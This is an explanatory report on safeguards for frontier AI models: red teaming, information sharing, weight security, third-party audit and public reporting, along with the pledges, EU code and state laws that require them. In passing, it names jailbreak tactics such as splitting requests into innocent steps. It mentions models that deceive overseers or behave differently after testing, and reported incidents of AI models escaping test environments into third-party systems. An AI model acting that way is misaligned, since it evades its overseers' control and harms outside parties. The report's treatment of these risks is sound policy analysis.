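# Consensus safeguards for frontier AI models: red teaming, information sharing, weight security, third-party audit and public reporting

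## What the five safeguards are and the terms they use

Companies, governments and outside experts use safeguards to keep frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, from causing large-scale harm. Five safeguards recur in official statements, company promises and expert proposals: adversarial testing before release (red teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting the trained model from theft, independent auditing, and public reporting of what a model can do and how it can go wrong. Companies promised most of these in some form in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023.

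The safeguards exist mainly for rare and very large harms, although developers also test for everyday failures such as bias and bad advice. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Capability Assessments*, member companies typically test whether a model can help someone develop and deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or do AI research by itself. Some also test whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it and undermine their control. This last test reflects a fear of losing control of a model altogether, so that it acts against the wishes of its developer and users and nobody has a clear way to stop it. These harms can overlap, since a model outside its developer's control could carry out a cyberattack that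 no person ordered.

### Foundation models, frontier models and weights

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could do a passable job on many tasks without explicit training for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy proposal, counts large language models as foundation models but excludes narrow models, such as those that only generate music. It also acknowledges that "broad" is hard to define precisely.

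A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the limit of current capability, but definitions vary. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, uses the term for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. Several US state laws base their definitions on the amount of computation used in training. Under a relative definition, a model can drop out of the category because newer ones overtake it, without becoming any less dangerous.

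A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the term in much the same way. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, but anyone who can access the file that holds them can in principle copy it.

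Copying a model is much cheaper than training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). To run the stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

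A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model because it controls the model only by running it. On its own servers, the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine, and the machine's owner can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers who publish their weights deliberately accept the same loss of control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that they can neither monitor nor decommission the copies. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

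### The life of a model

A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, images and other data. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Further training, called post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. During both stages the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment.

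The next stage is often internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments. This can happen long before release, or with no release planned. Release means giving outsiders access. Many frontier developers keep the weights and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), while others publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, the developer keeps changing the product with updates, new tools and new filters, and users use it in ways that nobody tested.

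Much of the danger from a frontier model arises before its public release. The weights can be stolen as soon as a useful checkpoint exists, and loss of control becomes a practical concern once the model is working inside the company's own systems. Customers can misuse the model only after release. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny should cover internal deployment and information security as well as public products. A test in the week before launch would come too late for a model already used inside the company for months.

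### The five safeguards

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to draw harmful output from the model or get around its protections, so that the developer learns of a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard before an attacker does. Both company staff and outside specialists do this work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how OpenAI brings in experts from particular fields. It also distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model plus the software, interface and other parts around it. The distinction matters because a filter may stop an answer that the model alone would have given. Most red teaming takes place between post-training and release, and a careful developer repeats it when the product changes.

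Information sharing means that developers tell one another and governments about dangerous capabilities, new ways around safeguards, and incidents, so that when one company finds a problem, the others don't stay exposed to it. The information can come from any stage, whether a training run, an internal deployment or a customer's account, and it loses value quickly if delayed. One channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose three mandates include information sharing among industry, government, academia and civil society.

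Weight security aims to prevent criminals, foreign states or employees from stealing a model's weights. It lasts the longest of the five safeguards, starting with the first checkpoint worth stealing and continuing for as long as the weights need protection. The developer's security staff keep all copies on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and watch for insiders who might take or leak a copy. These measures suit weights because weights are stored in one place. The know-how behind them is much harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes research techniques spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

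In a third-party audit, an independent organisation with access to non-public information checks a developer's practices and its safety and security claims against a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic audits of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the things that change fastest. An audit should detect when a company is mistaken about its own safety or is misrepresenting it.

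Public reporting is the developer's own account of its safety work, published mostly in two documents. A frontier AI framework sets out in advance which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Without this reporting, customers, researchers and officials have no way to know the limits of a model they rely on. Publication also makes it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly, because anyone can compare the framework with the system card.

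### Capability evaluation, red teaming, assessment and audit

People often use "capability evaluation", "red teaming", "third-party assessment" and "audit" interchangeably. Capability evaluation and red teaming are ways of testing. "Third-party" describes who does the work, so an outside firm that attacks a model is doing both red teaming and third-party assessment. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any activity that measures a property of a model or company, or confirms a claim about it, and "audit" for a systematic form of assessment that gives assurance about claims or compliance with standards. Usage varies even among specialists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists expert red teaming as one method of misuse evaluation, alongside automated tests and trials with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts benchmarks,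 which are repeatable and comparable across models, with red-team exercises, which are interactive and adapt to the model being tested.

To see the differences, suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon.

A capability evaluation measures how much the model can do that a weapon-maker would need. The VCT, for example, has 322 scenario-based questions, written by PhD-level virologists, on practical virology laboratory work. A low score supports the developer's claim if the testers made a real effort to draw out the model's full ability. A high score shows that the model knows things a weapon-maker would want to know, but not that a person could build a weapon with its help. Testing that requires an uplift trial, in which some participants work with the model and others with ordinary resources such as web search. Of all these tests, the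 trial most directly measures the "help" in the developer's claim. However, it is expensive, and its results depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks.

Red teamers would act as attackers to test the same claim, for example by rewording requests, splitting them into innocent-looking steps, or posing as legitimate scientists. If they can obtain dangerous instructions more than once, they have shown that the model can produce them, but not how much the instructions would add to what a determined person could find anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current exercises for ending once harmful content appears, and reports for rarely including a baseline without the model.

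If the red team finds nothing, the weight of that result depends on how rare the failure would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out with a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds between two hypotheses. Take a model that gives a harmful answer either to one prompt in 1,000 or, at the acceptable level, to one in 2,000. A fixed test of 520 prompts with no harmful answer multiplies the odds of the worse case by

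(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77,

which barely moves them. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean result cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. Dangerous biological help may belong with the rare failures, though nobody has good figures for its true rate.

A skilled red-team campaign can provide much more evidence than a single prompt. In Kaur's example, a campaign would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and once in ten against a safe one. One failed campaign would then reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would in the one-in-1,000 case. The comparison requires knowing how often the campaign succeeds against safe models, which an attack success rate alone doesn't show.

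In a third-party assessment, people who do not work for the developer assess the same claim. They can do this in several quite different ways, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains using an almost identical bioweapon claim.

| What the outsiders do | What they learn about the claim | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the developer's tests | Whether the reported scores hold up | A test that measures the wrong thing |
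| Review the test design | Whether the questions capture weapon-making or only general microbiology | Errors in how the developer ran the test |
| Review the whole argument | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Safeguards that work on paper and fail in use |
| Run tests of their own | Whether a different method gives the same answer | Whatever their own method handles badly |
| Attack the safeguards | Whether a skilled adversary can get help from the model | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |

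The phrase "independently tested" is therefore not very informative on its own, since it could refer to any row of the table. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, according to Brundage and colleagues.

An auditor checks whether the evidence supports the developer's statement. This means finding out whether the company ran the tests it describes on the model it released, whether it left out or softened an unwelcome result, whether it followed its own framework when the scores came in, and whether the safeguards it relied on are still switched on. The auditor needs test records, minutes of decisions, interviews with staff and some access to the model. The auditor would also check whether staff can use an internal version without the biological safeguards and how well the company protects the weights. A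 favourable audit gives outsiders reason to believe that the company did what it reports and drew fair conclusions. The developer's statement could still be false, because an audit cannot make up for biological tests that are too weak to detect the danger. The audit's conclusion also becomes outdated, and an update to the model can invalidate it within days.

### How the safeguards depend on one another

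Suppose that red teamers testing a model find a way of phrasing requests that gets past its biological safeguards. The developer adds a filter. Rival models may have the same weakness, so the developer shares the technique with other companies and with government. In its system card, the developer describes the kind of failure and the repair but leaves out the wording, which attackers could use. Outside readers can't verify the repair from the card, but an auditor can read the full record and check that the filter works in the version customers use. These measures protect the public only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

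Each of the five safeguards loses some of its value if any other is missing. Without red teaming, a company has little to report in a system card and an auditor has little to check. If there is no third-party audit, the public has to rely on the company's own claims. Poor weight security does the most damage, because theft of the weights can undo every protection the other four safeguards helped to build.

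The safeguards also interfere with one another. A detailed public report can give attackers useful information, which is one reason for a company to share with auditors what it cannot safely publish. Outside testers sometimes need a version of the model with fewer protections, and auditors may need to examine its internals, but RAND urges companies to let fewer people access the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest measures such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

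## How far the agreement goes

Evidence of broad agreement on the five safeguards comes from a 2023 survey of AI safety and governance specialists and from a series of agreements that companies have signed since then. The specialists endorsed almost every measure they were asked about, but the company agreements overlap less than the word "consensus" suggests.

### The 2023 expert survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities, non-profits and think tanks on 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, scoring statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly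 agree). Twenty statements were optional, so some have fewer answers. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement.

Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) supported red teaming, and the same number supported third-party model audits. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* has no single statement for any of the other three safeguards, but its response tables include several statements close to each.

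| Safeguard | What companies should do | Agree | Mean score | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Commission red teams | 98.0% | 1.76 | 51 |
| Third-party audit | Have outsiders audit models | 98.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| | Have outsiders audit company governance | 86.5% | 1.34 | 37 |
| Weight security | Protect against espionage | 97.4% | 1.63 | 38 |
| | Eventually match the security of intelligence agencies | 88.2% | 1.40 | 51 |
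| | Track copies of model weights | 76.9% | 1.31 | 39 |
| Information sharing | Report safety incidents | 96.1% | 1.72 | 51 |
| | Share security information within the industry | 92.1% | 1.49 | 38 |
| | Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 42.1% | 0.44 | 38 |
| Public reporting | Publish the results of external scrutiny | 89.5% | 1.42 | 38 |
| | Publish the results of internal risk assessments | 86.5% | 1.43 | 37 |

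Notifying other labs was the only one of the 50 statements that did not win a majority. The next lowest mean scores went to avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.64), letting rival labs scrutinise one another (0.72), notifying affected parties (0.89) and notifying a government before deployment (0.90). Few respondents opposed these ideas. Five of 38 rejected notifying other labs, while 17 were neutral or didn't know. Still, support was weakest where a company would have to give rivals or officials advance notice or a say in its work. On notifying a government, company staff averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5, although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

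Later reviewers of the survey thought its sample leaned towards people who already favoured strict safety measures. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies. Schuett and colleagues had chosen people mainly for their record in AGI safety and governance, and they concede that the list was probably biased towards experts they knew. Company staff also agreed most strongly, with a mean of 1.54 across all statements, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. That may be partly because the researchers based some statements on what companies already did or planned to do.

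However, the large share of company staff does not explain the results for red teaming and model audits. Academics scored both at 1.82, slightly above company staff, and civil society gave them 1.64 and 1.82. Model audits would have kept a majority even if all 41 people who didn't reply had rejected them, with support from 50 of the 92 invited experts, or 54%. The tilt towards safety specialists is a more serious problem, because it affects the academics and the non-profit staff too. A broader sample, including the aviation and nuclear safety engineers whom Schuett and colleagues suggest for future surveys, might answer differently.

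The reviewers also objected to the abstract wording. Two people can agree that companies should commission audits while one pictures a week of interviews and the other a permanent team of inspectors. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the wording raised agreement, but they consider it "a feature, not a bug", since standard-setters can start from a general endorsement and work out the details. None of the questions asked respondents to weigh the measures against their drawbacks, an omission that is harder to defend. One reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, which left little time to think about such trade-offs.

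The survey shows that specialists agreed in principle in the spring of 2023. It is good evidence that few people in the field thought red teaming or model audits were a bad idea, but poor evidence that they agreed on any particular version of either.

### From the White House to Seoul

Companies began to make joint promises two months later, in July 2023, when the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to conduct internal and external red teaming and to share information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* highlights these two promises. The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations.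 They agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but they did not promise an independent audit.

The pledge was non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those then available (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #16*). Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce (Saenz, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*). Several of these mainly sold software or chips, so the expansion brought few additional frontier models under the pledge.

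The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more international. The 16 original signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The number later reached 20. Signatories accepted much of the 2023 list as existing best practice and took on a new obligation to publish frontier AI frameworks stating what level of risk they would not accept. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

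The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, were the first joint promise that could, on paper, stop a release. But each company sets its own limits and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The frameworks setting out these limits were due at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed, speakers had shifted their focus from the risks of AI to its benefits.

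### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union instead attached a voluntary code to a binding law. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant to capture the most capable ones. The Act calls for a code of practice showing how providers can meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

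Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. Signatories can point to the Code as evidence that they comply, but Meta has to convince the Commission by other means.

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and its timetable gave the Commission the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Code is voluntary, but a company that ignores the matters it covers risks a penalty, which is not true of the White House or Seoul commitments.

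For the most capable models, the Act requires adversarial testing, cybersecurity protection and the reporting of serious incidents to the authorities. The Code, which adds detail, requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators to test a model unless they can show it is similar to one already found safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signatories send their full framework and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps people assess or reduce the risks.

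### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to hypothetical machines far beyond human ability. The company signatories were Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the document is two pages long. One of those pages is the signature page.

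The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
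2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

Recent incidents prompted the reference to hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered third-party systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

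The second and fourth layers fill a gap that Schuett and colleagues pointed out in 2023. In their survey, 86% of respondents supported an internal audit team and 81% a board risk committee, but the researchers found no public sign that AI companies had either. Under the third layer, companies can satisfy the Accord with either an auditor or an "evaluator", who might only run a few tests on a model. Such testing falls well short of an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

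The companies set no dates in September. The White House published five deadlines after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene the independent board committee.

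These dates are in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it has reached a conclusion about its safety.

Reports of the December meeting name SpaceX where the September reports name xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, for example, lists SpaceX with the other five companies. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and Musk runs the combined business, so both sets of reports refer to the same six participants.

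### The agreements compared

In the table below, "required" means that a signatory promises to do something, even if nobody can enforce the promise. "Encouraged" means that the agreement presents the action as an aim or an option.

| Agreement | Red teaming | Information sharing | Weight security | Third-party audit | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Required | Required | Required for unreleased weights | Absent | Required |
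| Seoul, 2024 | Required | Encouraged | Required for unreleased weights | Encouraged, as outside evaluation | Required, except for sensitive details |
| EU Code, 2025 | Required | Required, as incident reports to authorities | Required, with exceptions | Required as outside model evaluation, with exceptions; company audit absent | Required in summary, where it helps with risk |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Absent by name; monitoring of capabilities required | Absent; regular meetings on standards | Absent | Required | Absent |

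The Accord requires an outside check, which the 2023 commitments did not, but it omits most of what those commitments included. A company could comply with all four layers without publishing anything about its models. It could also leave its weights poorly protected, because the cybersecurity in the first layer concerns what models do to other people's systems. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which may lead them to exchange information about risks, but they did not commit to reporting a dangerous capability or an incident to anyone outside their own company.

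The Accord's omissions do not cancel earlier promises. All six companies had accepted the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had also joined the White House commitments of 2023. The omissions still matter because the Accord is the newest of the four agreements and the only one with a government deadline this winter, so companies are likely to focus on what officials will ask about in January.

Membership has narrowed too. The six don't include Amazon or Microsoft, which both signed in 2023 and again in Seoul, or any Chinese company. No agreement has brought all the leading developers to support all five safeguards. The EU Code comes closest in content, but Meta rejected it.

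### Binding law or voluntary pledge

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no new regulatory requirements on the companies, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Several US states have already enacted some of them.

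People who want less regulation see the voluntary form as an advantage. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions open.

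One argument for restraint in regulation is that technology moves faster than legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI. Trump argued that models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can pursue people who misuse them. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Zuckerberg presented the audits as a way to assure customers that the technology works as intended, in remarks carried by The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Opponents of regulation often add that fixed compliance costs burden small competitors most.

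The point about speed is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute but a weaker one against requiring audits by law, because lawmakers can require an audit and leave the methods to a standards body. Commercial incentives also have limits, since most of the harm from a public catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made this objection in comments that Duball reports, and called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

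None of the four layers lets one company inspect another, although the president offered mutual policing as another substitute for enforcement. "They're going to be policing each other," he said, as reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Scrutiny by rival labs was also among the least popular ideas in the 2023 survey. The independent auditor is the only real outside check, and the companies are free to choose one. The Accord names no auditors, as *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) pointed out. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman and so has a commercial interest in the answer, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors.

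### Who may stop a release

An auditor under the Accord can tell the board that a model's controls do not work. The board committee must then ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the company has not promised to hold the model back until then. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have to hold the model back if the risk exceeded the limits the company had set. Of the four arrangements, only the European one rests on a law that lets an outsider force a company to hold a model back. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

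In the 2023 survey, 92% of the experts agreed that companies should pause training if they detected dangerous capabilities. Company staff agreed less strongly, with an average score of 1.36, compared with 1.91 for both academics and civil society. Again, the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

The US government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups objected to a confidential process that gives officials priority access to models. While the terms remain secret, outsiders cannot know what officials have agreed to do if they find a serious danger.

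### Open weights

All of these agreements are poorly suited to companies that publish their weights. The 2023 and Seoul commitments commit companies to protecting unreleased weights from theft but leave them free to publish those same weights. The EU Code's security duties for a model end once its provider makes the weights public. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little.

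Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should refrain from open-sourcing models that are unsafe to release openly. Although 84% agreed, 14% disagreed, one of the highest levels of opposition to any statement. Supporters of open release value the chance for independent researchers and smaller firms to study and adapt a model without the developer's permission. Opponents give more weight to the fact that nobody can recall a model once it is released. Agreement on "weight security" hides this dispute, because both sides can support protecting weights that a developer wants to keep secret.

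### Whether the measures are enough

Some critics believe the five safeguards would be inadequate even if every company carried them out. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement.

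They argue that red teaming can reveal a dangerous tendency, and an audit can confirm that the company reported it honestly, but neither shows how to remove it. If developers do not know how to control a system more capable than themselves, better information will not solve the problem. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards. And as long as companies race one another, each has a reason to treat a worrying result as something to patch quickly. On this view, developers should stop before they build a system more capable than themselves, because a failure could be impossible to reverse.

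Opponents of a pause reply that it would delay medical and scientific benefits, and that countries or companies that ignored it would gain ground on those that complied. Supporters answer that this calls for an international agreement with verification, which does not yet exist. Much of the disagreement is about whether warning signs would appear early and clearly enough for developers to act on them while continuing to build.

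The views of the industry and its critics overlap. Before the White House meeting, several of the developers who attended had called for slower frontier development, with Amodei the most outspoken. The Accord they signed does not limit the pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei said after the meeting that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

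## Deciding which developers, models and moments are covered

Rules for testing, securing and auditing frontier models must first define which models they cover, which companies have duties and when those duties begin. Lawmakers have mostly used numerical thresholds, chiefly for training computation and the developer's annual revenue. A company can check early whether it meets these thresholds, whereas it may not know how dangerous a model is until after training and testing. But computation and revenue are only proxies for danger, so some dangerous models will fall below the thresholds.

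### The thresholds in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, set the pattern for US states. The enacted text, included in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

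New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied only to models whose computing had also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828* replaced the act's definitions with California's, and Illinois then adopted nearly the same ones.

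In all three states, revenue determines how much a developer must disclose. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model. That report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but does not have to mention any danger. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and tell the state about risks from internal use. Illinois also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year.

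The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower and has no revenue threshold.

| Law | Models | Developers with the fullest duties | Starting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
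| EU, AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Any provider of such a model on the EU market | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |

From January 2027, Illinois will require a large developer that releases a model to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but it will not require developers to have a framework until a year later. This gap should matter little, because California already requires a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

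New York's law exempts academic research on AI models at the state's accredited colleges and universities. New York and Illinois both define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a government agency that trained its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer under either law.

Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission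 considers the argument. Safeguards do not remove these duties, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk.

### What each threshold misses

The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. As data and training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

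A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An internal note had made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). This order of work is risky because, if the Commission raises the threshold, it will depend more on those other criteria to cover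 efficient models that fall below it.

A revenue threshold reduces compliance costs mainly for well-funded developers with few customers, because few small companies can afford 10^26 operations. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train the world's most capable model and publish only the short report. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

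Capability thresholds come closest to measuring the danger itself, but a developer can apply them only once it has a model to test, and by then the weights may already be worth stealing. The results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation.

A developer can use its judgment to account for dangers that no legislator foresaw. However, a company that sets a limit also bears the burden when its model crosses it, which gives it a reason to set the limit high. The state laws rely heavily on developers' judgment. They use compute and revenue to determine which companies need a framework, but each company chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework. This division is reasonable for models above 10^26 operations. Below that, the state laws require nothing, while the European Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic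 risk.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three state laws share a definition of the danger that frameworks must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

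- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

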